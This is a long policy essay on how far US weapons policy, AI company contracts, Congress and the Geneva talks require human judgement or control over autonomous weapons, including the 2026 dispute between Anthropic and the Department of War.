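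The cargo trucks on the convoy road are a less obvious case. They seem to be typical military vehicles, and so military objectives by nature, but the restriction would not help a munition tell them from civilian trucks, so the other limits would still be necessary. The draft before the Geneva experts in August 2026 contained neither this restriction nor the ban on targeting people.

### What Stop Killer Robots wants to ban

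Non-governmental organisations founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013. UNA-UK (2018), a member, describes the campaign's goals as a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons, and a treaty to retain meaningful human control over the use of force.

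## What the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" asks

The United States has resisted the phrase "human control" and relies instead on one sentence in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Under that sentence, autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons "will be designed to allow" the people who command and operate them to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

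The phrase "will be designed to allow" makes this a rule for the people who develop and buy weapons. A weapon complies if it makes judgement possible, even if no one exercises it. Suppose the commander on the convoy road launches his munition without looking at the surveillance pictures. If the munition, its manual and his training gave him a proper chance to judge the strike, he has not broken this rule. He may have broken others, because the directive also requires people who use these weapons to take "appropriate care" and obey the law of war. If the weapon uses AI, the Department's ethical principles also require personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care". This adds a duty to judge to the duty to design for judgement, but both depend on what "appropriate" means.

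The sentence covers both commanders and operators but does not specify how to divide the work between them. A commander might choose the road, the hours and the number of munitions, and leave the operator nothing to do except launch them.

The judgement must also be "over the use of force", which is broader than judgement over each engagement. Someone who sends a munition to search an area has made a decision about the use of force, even if ten engagements follow. *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) describes one use of autonomy as selecting and engaging specific targets that the commander or operator "did not know of" when activating the weapon. Article 36 demanded control over individual attacks to limit this use of autonomy.

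Other parts of the directive give an inspector more to check. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intend, and otherwise stop or ask for more input. Trained operators must be able to understand its interface, see its status and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and the armed services must certify that its operators have the training to exercise judgement. An inspector could test whether the convoy munition stops searching after ten minutes, but the directive gives no figure for how long a search may last or how much the commander must know about the road.

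### Why the directive does not require a human in the loop

American policy does not require a human in the loop, meaning someone who must approve every strike, although people often believe it does. The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the directive. The policy sentence explicitly applies to autonomous weapons, which the Department of Defense defines as needing nothing more from an operator once they are active. If the sentence required a person to approve each engagement, no autonomous weapon could comply, and senior officials would have no reason to review them. The policy also does not require a person to always be on the loop, supervising the weapon, because the definition is not limited to operator-supervised weapons.

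In *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the Geneva experts, the American delegation explained that the policy sentence reflects "a deliberate decision to permit weapons" that are programmed to make "decisions" related to targeting. The delegation itself put the quotation marks around "decisions". In its view, the machine only carries out what people have decided, and those people remain responsible.

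The semi-autonomous category may contribute to the confusion, because an operator must select the targets or target group for those weapons. The directive also allows weapons that select their own targets, but they usually need extra approval from senior officials.

### Judgment and control

The 2018 paper is the fullest American account of why the directive refers to judgment. It starts from the idea that the purpose of force is to carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. On this view, the main concern is to avoid "unintended engagements", such as accidental attacks on civilians or friendly troops. Even a strike on an authorised target can be unintended if the facts have changed since it was authorised, for instance if the two sides have agreed a ceasefire.

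Control is one means of avoiding such strikes, but the delegation argues that it is neither sufficient nor always necessary. It is insufficient because an operator might control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise little judgment if she is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve whatever the weapon recommends. Article 36 uses almost the same example and agrees that such an operator is a poor safeguard. It concludes that control has to be meaningful, whereas the Americans conclude that control is the wrong thing to measure.

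The United States argues that control is not always necessary, and cites a system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. When the system detects an imminent collision, it takes control from the pilot for a few seconds, steers the aircraft away and then hands control back. This shows that taking control from a person can serve his intentions, but it is an unusually easy case because a pilot practically never wants to hit the ground. A commander who wants to destroy a convoy may change his mind if a bus pulls in among the trucks, and the munition would have to detect the bus to serve his intentions.

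The delegation also describes two ways a commander can exercise judgment in advance, so that the machine doesn't have to assess whether anything is a military objective. He can confine the weapon to an area that is itself a military objective, such as an enemy headquarters complex, much as he would aim artillery at it. Or he can use a weapon that reacts only to a signature that civilian objects generally lack, such as the signals of an enemy radar. Neither method would help much on the convoy road, because civilians use it and the trucks resemble civilian freight vehicles. The commander would have to rely on his knowledge of the traffic and on keeping the search short.

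This is why "appropriate" is meant to be flexible. According to the paper, the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, between land, sea and air, between kinds of war, and between functions of the same weapon. Less human involvement may be more appropriate in defences such as the Phalanx gun, the Aegis system on warships and the Patriot air defence system, because they can hit incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner. The delegation expects more such cases as the technology improves.

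The American position also has a legal argument. The treaties on the law of armed conflict have never set general standards for how people control weapons. Their aims are distinction, proportionality and precautions, and control may help to achieve these, but it "is not, and should not be, an end in itself". Supporters of meaningful human control can accept most of this. The ICRC also bases its position on the judgements that the law requires, and Horowitz and Scharre's version of meaningful human control does not require anyone to be able to recall a launched missile. The main disagreement is over whether states should agree on a minimum standard of control. In 2018 the United States opposed new international standards because new technology might soon make them obsolete, and preferred that each state review its own weapons.

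### How much the phrase rules out

The best argument for the American phrase is that automation can carry out a person's intention more exactly than the person can by hand. A guided missile is more likely than an unguided one to hit the target the pilot chose. The United States makes the same claim for weapons that find their own targets within a category, including the SMArt 155 shell, which Article 36 used to show why the search area should be small. In a later paper, the United States (2019) argued that autonomy could reduce civilian casualties and make it easier to investigate possible violations of the law. A rule requiring manual control everywhere would give up these benefits. It would also make some defences useless, since a sailor cannot approve every shot at a salvo of missiles seconds from her ship.

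The argument from speed is convincing for that ship, but it depends on the target as much as on the time available. Very little that flies at a warship at missile speed is civilian. An attack on a road might also be urgent, but there the commander needs more time because he may be wrong about what is on it.

Intention is also a loose standard, because a weapon can satisfy a vague intention more easily than a precise one. If a commander intends to destroy one convoy, a strike on any other truck is unintended. But if he intends to destroy military trucks anywhere in the province this month, a strike on almost any military truck there is intended, even if he knew nothing about the circumstances of that strike. The directive limits this somewhat by also counting unacceptable harm to civilians as unintended.

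Critics mostly object that nobody has defined the standard. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepts that the sentence recognises the value of human judgment, which it considers essential for complying with international humanitarian law, but says the 2023 revision missed an opportunity to clear up the ambiguity. The Arms Control Association points out that the new version again leaves "appropriate levels" unexplained. The Department therefore sets the standard, applies it and decides whether it has complied. The sentence does not rule out any type of target or weapon, whereas the ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people.

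The Department could publish a normal range for human judgment even though the right level varies. The appropriate dose of a medicine also varies between patients, but a pharmacist can look up the normal range and notice when a prescription is far outside it. The Department could, for example, state the longest search it would normally allow over a road that civilians use. This would keep the flexibility and give outsiders something to check. The phrase does exclude a weapon that gives commanders and operators no real opportunity for judgment, and the testing rules exclude one that behaves unpredictably. Beyond that, the phrase's effect depends on the officials who apply it.

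### What Anthropic refused

A 2026 contract dispute showed how much can depend on these words. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, a language model made by the American AI company Anthropic, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War, had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". These limits were purely contractual. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Department used the model.

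In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide services without the restrictions.

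In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, refused the day before the deadline. He called partially autonomous weapons vital and said that even fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence, but he objected that today's AI models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them and that the necessary guardrails do not exist yet. He said that Anthropic had offered to help make the models more reliable and that the Department had not accepted.

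The Department denied wanting what Anthropic refused to allow. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that it did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", as Common Dreams reported. But the two sides may have meant different things. Amodei used the term "fully autonomous weapons" for ones that choose and attack targets by themselves, with people "out of the loop entirely". If a commander switched on a network of drones and an AI model then selected and engaged the targets, Amodei would probably call the network fully autonomous. Parnell could reply that the commander was involved, and the directive would allow the network if the commander's judgment was "appropriate". Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) also suggested that the dispute might come down to how each side defined "autonomous", and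 quoted an Anthropic spokesperson who complained that the Department's last offer contained "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will".

The two sides also disagreed about who should decide. On 27 February, just over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the supply chain label and accused the company of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. One of his officials later said Anthropic had proposed that the Department call the company in real time to ask for exceptions to its limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that the company had sought any restriction on operational decisions apart from its usage policies. Anthropic said its two exceptions concerned broad areas of use and that operational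 decisions belonged to the military.

Hegseth's complaint still has some merit. A supplier that forbids a whole category of use limits what commanders can do with its product, even if it never comments on a particular mission. Anthropic argued that it knew best what its model could not do reliably, which is the kind of knowledge that testing under the directive is meant to provide. The Department could have tested the model and decided for itself, but Anthropic did not have to sell it for the forbidden use.

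### What OpenAI's clause secures

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department on the day of the deadline. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" among the company's red lines. The restriction in the contract is narrower. The contract allows use for all lawful purposes, and it bars the Department from using the model to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

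The phrase "human control" never appears in Directive 3000.09, the obvious place to look for such a requirement. The contract cites the directive in its next sentence, on testing. It requires human judgment, and the United States told the Geneva experts in 2018 that judgment and control are distinct. The directive comes closest to requiring control in its definition of semi-autonomous weapons, under which an operator must keep control over the selection of targets. But a weapon that fails this condition is classed as autonomous, and the directive permits autonomous weapons.

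On a literal reading, then, the directive contains no prohibition that would make the clause apply. The law may not add much either, at least as the US government reads it, since the 2018 paper finds no general standard of control in the treaties. The clause would still apply if some other policy required human control, such as an order that an operator must approve every strike in a certain area, but the Department could withdraw that order.

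OpenAI could argue for a looser reading in which "human control" includes human judgment. Department policy requires judgment for every autonomous weapon, so the clause would then cover them all. The Department could answer that a model does not "independently" direct a weapon if a commander has exercised an appropriate level of judgment, perhaps by setting the area and hours of operation. In that case the clause only repeats the directive, which is much weaker than the red line. It would still turn an internal policy into a contractual promise, and OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Department broke the terms.

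OpenAI also says the contract refers to the laws and policies on autonomous weapons as they exist today, so later changes could not loosen the limits. In the wording OpenAI published, the directive is the only weapons policy with a date, which appears in the sentence on testing. Tying the contract to the current directive would protect OpenAI if the directive were later weakened, but the current directive would still not require human control.

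OpenAI relies on more than the clause. It provides its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety systems and keeps cleared employees "in the loop". It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on the device itself, which the contract does not allow. This is a real obstacle for a munition that has to work when the enemy is jamming its data link, but less of one for a network in which software far from the launcher chooses a target and sends the position over a working connection. The employees in the loop are engineers and researchers who help with the deployment and improve the systems, and OpenAI does not say that they would approve strikes.

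On 2 March OpenAI announced additional wording specifying that the Department may not deliberately track Americans, even with personal data it has bought. It announced no new wording on weapons. A comparable addition on weapons would have named the decisions a person must make, such as selecting each target.

| | Contractual limit on autonomous weapons | Who decides whether a use is within it |
|---|---|---|
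| Anthropic's terms | No lethal autonomous warfare | The words of the contract, which the parties could interpret differently |
| The Department's demand | Any lawful use | The Department, subject to the law |
| OpenAI's contract | No independent direction of weapons where law, regulation or policy requires human control | Largely the Department, because it writes the policy |

### The dispute in the courts

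Anthropic challenged the supply chain label in two courts because the Department had relied on two laws. On 27 August 2026, the California court ruled largely for the company. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the company did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk under the first law, which concerns sabotage and subversion by an adversary.

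On the second law, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled two to one for the Department on 25 September. It held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (summarised in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it.

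Both cases are about how the government may treat a supplier that refuses its terms. Even the California court accepted that the Department is free to choose its AI suppliers, so a complete victory for Anthropic would not require the Department to accept a contractual limit on autonomous weapons.

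## What the 2023 revision of the American directive changed

The Department of Defense decides whether a weapon complies with Directive 3000.09, and it can also rewrite the directive. It issued the original on 21 November 2012 and updated some titles and references in May 2017. The amended text, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), lists these updates as administrative changes. The current version took effect on 25 January 2023.

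Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reported the official reasons for the revision: advances in technology and changes in the Department's structure and in the security environment. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Department's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, led the revision. Scharre (2023), who had led the group that drafted the original directive, published a commentary on the new text. Horowitz and Scharre had co-written the 2015 account of meaningful human control.

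### The two texts side by side

The Department of Defense kept the central sentence of the directive and most of its structure.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy sentence | Weapons "shall be designed to allow" appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force | The same, with "will" instead of "shall" | Stayed |
| Person using the weapon | "Human operator" | "Operator", which still means a person | Reworded |
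| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, geographic area and other constraints | Added to |
| Who approves development | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics; chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Reworded |
| Who approves fielding | The same three officials | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Reworded |
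| Working group | None | A group of officials from across the Department advises on reviews | Added |
| AI ethics principles | None | Any AI in the weapon must be consistent with them | Added |
| Later changes to a weapon | Testers check every change | Testers check changes as the director of operational testing directs, and substantial changes need a new senior review | Reworded and added to |

The new list of approving officials mostly reflects a reorganisation, since the Department had divided the old acquisition post in two.

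The glossary still requires the operator to be a person, so dropping the word "human" does not let software fill that role. In 2012, a weapon counted as semi-autonomous only if "human control is retained" over the selection of targets. The 2023 definition uses "operator control" instead. The obligation is the same, but the directive no longer contains the phrase "human control", which OpenAI's contract uses.

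### Which weapons need senior review

All autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons undergo testing and a legal review and follow the ordinary rules for buying weapons. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, which begins after the preliminary design, and again before fielding. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use by any route, including a prototype project, so an army that sends twenty trial munitions to the front for use against the enemy is fielding them.

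Suppose the US Army wanted to buy the munition from the convoy road. If soldiers would use it only against convoys an operator has selected, it is semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review. If it also has a mode in which it searches a road for any military truck, it needs that review, because the exemption covers only weapons with no intended autonomous mode. The Army could not avoid the review by calling "military cargo trucks" the selected group, because under the 2023 glossary neither a general class of targets nor a particular model of tank or aircraft is a specific target group.

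Some autonomous weapons are exempt too. An operator must supervise the weapon, and it may select only materiel, meaning equipment and not people. It must be for local defence of a base with people in it, or of a crewed ship, aircraft or vehicle, against attacks that are "time-critical" or so numerous that they could overwhelm the defenders. A gun that shoots down rockets aimed at a barracks would qualify, as would a launcher on a hill several kilometres away if it belongs to the network that defends the barracks.

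A supervised weapon that defends uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations is also exempt. For example, an uncrewed patrol boat could carry a gun that shoots down attacking drones while a sailor ashore watches and can stop the gun.

The last exemption is for autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel. A jammer that finds hostile drones and disrupts their radio links, for example, does not need a supervisor.

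None of these exemptions for autonomous weapons covers one that selects people as targets, so such a weapon always needs senior review. The ICRC would ban it, but three officials could approve it in the United States.

The directive does not apply to mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, unarmed platforms or cyber capabilities. Horowitz told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies govern cyber systems and that the Department saw no need to add these systems to the directive. The 2023 text also excludes systems that "are not weapon systems". This exclusion presumably covers software that only recommends targets to a person, even if that person accepts nearly every recommendation.

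Human Rights Watch asked for more clarity about who determines whether a weapon needs a review. The first decision seems to lie with the armed service or agency developing the weapon, which is responsible for submitting it. The Department's purchasing rules must require a written record of any decision that a weapon is exempt, both before development and before fielding. A service that is unsure can ask the new Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, whose members come from the policy, acquisition, research, legal, AI and testing offices and from the Joint Staff. The group gives this advice on request, but the directive gives it no power to require a review of a weapon that a service has wrongly classed as exempt.

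### What the officials must verify

The development review looks at designs and plans, and the fielding review at what testers have shown.

| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design includes what commanders and operators need to exercise it | Tests of the weapon, its interface, manuals and training have demonstrated that they can |
| Time and area | The weapon keeps to the limits that commanders and operators intend, or else stops or asks for input | No separate check |
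| Risk to bystanders | The design and planned use account for risks to non-targets | No separate check |
| Failure and tampering | The design makes both less likely and less harmful | Protections are in place, and someone monitors for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Testers have assessed performance in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
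| Training and interface | No separate check | Users have adequate training, and the interface is clear to them |
| AI ethics principles | Plans exist to follow them | The use of AI will be consistent with them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

At the development review, the officials would examine how the convoy munition distinguishes a military truck from a freight vehicle and what happens if it can't. By the fielding review, they would need evidence from soldiers using the real screen and manual. If those soldiers often misunderstood where the munition would search, it should fail the review, even if its sensors worked perfectly.

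Besides measuring accuracy on a range, testers must pit the weapon against an adaptive enemy. The convoy munition, for example, would have to face an enemy who paints his trucks like freight vehicles or heats empty decoys. Testers must also look for unexpected emergent behaviour and check that the system survives cyber attacks. If it uses AI, they must confirm that the AI is robust and that engineers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms with new data.

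The directive sets no numerical standard for any of this, though it gives the under secretary for research and engineering oversight of research priorities that include minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. The 2023 glossary explains that minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The Department didn't want the requirement read as a demand for the lowest possible risk, which would mean never firing. The explanation makes sense, but it also means that the acceptable number of unintended engagements depends on how much officials value the mission.

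### When a changed weapon needs a new review

A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or the countermeasures it is likely to face differ substantially from those the earlier approval covered. Correcting a fault in the convoy munition's battery display would not require a new review, but moving the munition from desert tracks to roads through towns probably would, even if engineers changed nothing in it.

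Software that changes often is harder to judge. A developer might retrain the munition's image recognition every month, with each version only slightly different from the last. The directive's standard of comparison is the weapon that officials approved, not last month's version, so many small updates can add up to a substantial difference. To catch this, the services must also monitor for changes in the design or environment that call for more testing.

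### The waiver for urgent need

The Deputy Secretary of Defense, the Department's second-ranking official, can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. Suppose an enemy starts attacking American bases with a new kind of drone, and a company has an autonomous interceptor that falls outside the exemptions. The Deputy Secretary could let the Army field it without waiting for three officials to check everything in the table above.

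A waiver removes the need to obtain the two approvals and to verify the items on the list. The policy sentence on human judgment, the separate testing requirements, and the duty to use the weapon lawfully remain in force. The interceptor would still have to go through realistic tests, but no senior official outside the service would have to review the results before soldiers used it. The directive sets no time limit on waivers and does not define an urgent need.

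### What became looser and what became stricter

The 2023 revision widened the exemptions from senior review. The 2012 text exempted an autonomous weapon defending a crewed ship or vehicle only if the weapon was on board, and it did not mention networked defence of bases. The revision also added an exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, which is broader than the one for places and vehicles with people in them because it does not mention local defence or time-critical attacks. Read literally, it could cover a weapon that destroys a missile launcher miles from an uncrewed boat because the launcher might threaten the boat.

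This is odd because the usual argument for letting a machine fire without approval is that sailors will die if it waits, and the boat has no sailors. An uncrewed boat also has nobody aboard to defend it, so an automatic gun may be its only protection, and an operator must still be able to stop the gun. These are good reasons to exempt a gun that shoots down incoming drones, but weak reasons to leave out the other limits.

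The Department also dropped a rule about lost communications. The 2012 text required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform would not choose new targets by itself if it lost contact with its operator. A drone designed to switch to autonomous attack when jammed would still need senior review, because its autonomous mode is intended. But the new exemption depends on what the makers intend, whereas the old rule concerned what the drone would do when its link failed. If a software fault could make the drone start choosing targets, only the general requirements for safety and testing now cover it.

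Waivers became easier to request. The 2012 directive joined the three officials who "may request" a waiver with "and", and it did not let a waiver remove the requirement for a legal review. The 2023 version uses "or", so one official is enough, and it omits the exception for legal reviews. The services must still conduct those reviews under another part of the directive, but a waiver could release the senior officials from verifying that a review has taken place.

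Some of the testing language is softer as well. The 2012 measures were supposed to "ensure" that weapons work as expected, while the 2023 measures are supposed to provide "sufficient confidence" that they will. The new wording is more realistic, since no test programme can ensure how a weapon will behave in a war. The revision also gives the director of operational testing more discretion over which later changes to a weapon need testing and how much.

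Other changes made the policy stricter. Reviewers must now consider the area of an engagement and the risks to non-targets. The services must monitor weapons after fielding them and keep records of exemptions. The definition of "specific target group" also closes a loophole.

The AI ethics principles, which the Department adopted in 2020, may be the most demanding addition. They require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" includes the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". A strict reading would require a way to stop an AI-guided munition that has no data link. A timer or an automatic shutdown might be enough, but a timer does not detect unintended behaviour, and the directive does not specify whether either would meet the requirement.

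Officials presented the changes as modest. Horowitz described "minor clarifications and refinements" (Inside Defense) and stressed to reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch agreed that the revision did not radically change the policy, and for that reason called it an inadequate response to the dangers. Klare (2023) wrote in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment* that the new version "seems designed" to help bring autonomous weapons into the arsenal.

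Experts and advocates who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) in February mostly thought the revision had turned a vague process into one that officials could follow. The document had grown from 15 pages to 24, adding a full-page flowchart and the working group but no major new limits on development. The clearer process fits Klare's reading, since a company is more likely to invest in an autonomous weapon if it knows how to get one approved. The text supports Horowitz on the main policy, but "clarifications" is too mild a word for the new exemption and the broader waiver.

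The original directive had also worried its critics less than one might expect. The 2012 text let supervised weapons use lethal force to defend bases and ships and let senior officials approve other weapons, so it was an approval requirement rather than a moratorium. But Stop Killer Robots (2013) read it as allowing only non-lethal fully autonomous weapons for up to ten years unless senior officials waived the policy. The ten years presumably came from a clause under which the directive would expire in November 2022 if the Department did not renew it.

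### What is known about its use

The public knows very little about how the Department has applied the review. Human Rights Watch quoted a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through the review. When campaigners asked about this in January 2023, a defence official said he could not comment on individual weapons. A spokesperson gave DefenseScoop (2023) the same answer that September. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), senior officials have still not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing or has developed lethal autonomous weapons.

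The Department may have reviewed weapons in secret, the services may have developed only weapons that fit the exemptions, or they may have wrongly classed some weapons as exempt, which the review exists to prevent. An outsider cannot tell which explanation is correct.

Congress has given itself better access through three annual defence laws, which the Congressional Research Service summarises:

- The law for fiscal year 2024 requires the Secretary of Defense to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons.
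- The law for 2025 requires a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, until the end of 2029.
- The law for 2026 requires the Department to notify Congress of any waiver.

These duties cover the most important facts, but the information goes to Congress, not the public. A committee that received a waiver notice could ask what the urgent need was. The yearly reports may be less useful for finding weapons a service has wrongly classed as semi-autonomous, because the Department could leave them out of the reports for the same reason it did not review them.

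### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered another revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required yearly reviews afterwards. The Department does not appear to have published a replacement by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. But the Department could have issued a new version without releasing it, since the law only requires it to inform the committees.

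The memorandum gives some idea of what a new version might contain. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for ensuring that no company can disable or restrict an AI system that the military depends on. It also requires AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This requirement is notable because the same government told the Geneva experts that control was the wrong thing to measure. But the definition describes a property of the system, and the memorandum does not mention human judgment over the use of force.

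A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Secretary Hegseth. Gallego (2026) feared a revision that speeds up fielding, compresses testing or "curtails the ability of commanders and operators to exercise human judgement". DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported his warning that an enemy could trick hastily fielded weapons into hitting friendly troops or civilians so that an ally would close its bases to American forces. Horowitz was less worried, saying in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, though he thought Congress should put the human role in decisions about force into law.

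A Department official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive does not require this in the usual sense of the phrase, but the official may have meant that a person always decides to activate the weapon. If the new version used the phrase, it would need to define it.

Others want the rewrite to cover more. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. This would address the exclusion of systems that are not weapons, but it would also send much more software to the same few officials.

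### What the AI strategy and the new command mean for review

In January 2026, Hegseth told the Department to become an "'AI-first' warfighting force". Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that his order that month on "any lawful use" implied that the Department would reassess earlier restraints. Neither instruction replaced the directive, but both put pressure on a review that depends on a few people having time to look closely.

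Some of those people may be missing. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that, according to an audit, the office the Department chose in 2022 to oversee its responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. The directive requires weapons with AI to follow the Department's responsible AI strategy, so someone has to check whether they do. Liang adds that the Department's budget request would cut the proposed budget of the operational testing office by two-thirds. That office approves test plans for major programmes and directs the testing of later changes. Cuts of this size make thorough reviews less likely, though an unfilled post does not show that any particular review was careless.

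Hegseth has also reorganised how the Department buys such weapons. In the summer he created the post of manager for unmanned systems, which reports directly to the top of the Department (Williams (2026), in *Under new management*). Under his counter-drone memorandum of 5 November, officials must record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". The memorandum still requires legal reviews, which now reach the Department's general counsel through the legal adviser of a counter-drone task force. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, found that the corrected version omits a line about coordinating a fielding review. The Department did not immediately explain why.

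Many counter-drone weapons would not need senior review anyway, because they defend bases against materiel under an operator's supervision. The memorandum may have a larger effect on incentives, because an official who refuses a request now creates a record that others can hold against him. As Vincent describes it, the memorandum does not create a similar record for an approval that goes wrong.

The largest change, an Autonomous Warfare Command, is still only a plan. Hegseth announced it on 30 September, and it would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). It would build up cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. The team setting it up aims to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and start operations by 1 October 2027, according to a memorandum obtained by Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets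 near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memorandum, the Secretary can delegate existing authorities if Congress does not act.

The command is supposed to have "service-like authorities", possibly including the power to buy weapons, and the 2023 directive was not written with such a command in mind. The directive makes the military departments, the defence agencies and one combatant command, Special Operations Command, responsible for designing and testing weapons and submitting them for review. Other combatant commanders are responsible mainly for using weapons properly. An autonomous weapon would still need senior approval whoever bought it, but unless the rewritten directive names the new command, it may be unclear who must submit the weapon and certify its operators. If the command both developed the weapons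 and planned their use, it would also be judging its own need for speed.

### What Congress has proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June. The draft would write the 2023 review procedure into law, so the Department could no longer abolish it by issuing a new directive. It would also create a record of failures and near misses, and prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. According to the committee's summary, the bill would also permit a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems.

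The draft Senate bill, as quoted by Liang, would require the Department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive's policy sentence requires designers only to make that judgment possible. The bill would make the Department responsible for whether people use it, although NOTUS points out that the bill does not specify what that judgment would involve.

The draft is more specific about the weapons. They would have to let humans supervise them, intervene or stop them, and take manual control if something fails. They would also have to record how they selected their targets. These records would let an investigator work out why a munition struck one truck rather than another, which is difficult if the only evidence is a commander's memory of what he expected.

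The House version is shorter. A House Armed Services Committee print of the bill lists a section on updating the policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems, which Liang describes as covering many of the same issues while leaving more to the Department. Liang was unsure whether the Senate's rules would win final passage.

If the Senate's wording became law, it could prohibit some weapons that the directive allows. A munition with no data link cannot be supervised after launch, even if it searches only briefly and its commander knows the road well. Under the current directive, three officials could approve such a weapon.

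## The text agreed in Geneva on control and human judgement

In 2023, states mandated the Group of Governmental Experts to formulate "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Group was therefore writing the contents of an agreement without knowing whether it would be a treaty, a declaration or something else.

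The chair, Robert in den Bosch, proposed a first draft at the Group's second session in 2024 and kept revising it, so delegates called it the rolling text. Every version was provisional, and the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 begins with the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". This allowed several states to ask in the final week to delete sentences they had tolerated for two years.

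### How the word "human" moved

By 2025 the central phrase was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The chair wrote a background paper about it (Reaching Critical Will, *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, 2025), but delegations were still debating its meaning that September (Varella, *Make It or Break It*, 2025). Pakistan explained the two terms at that session, according to an article in the Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21 (*‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나*, 2026). It described judgement as applying the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions to an attack, and control as the ability to act on the resulting decisions, for example by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its target.

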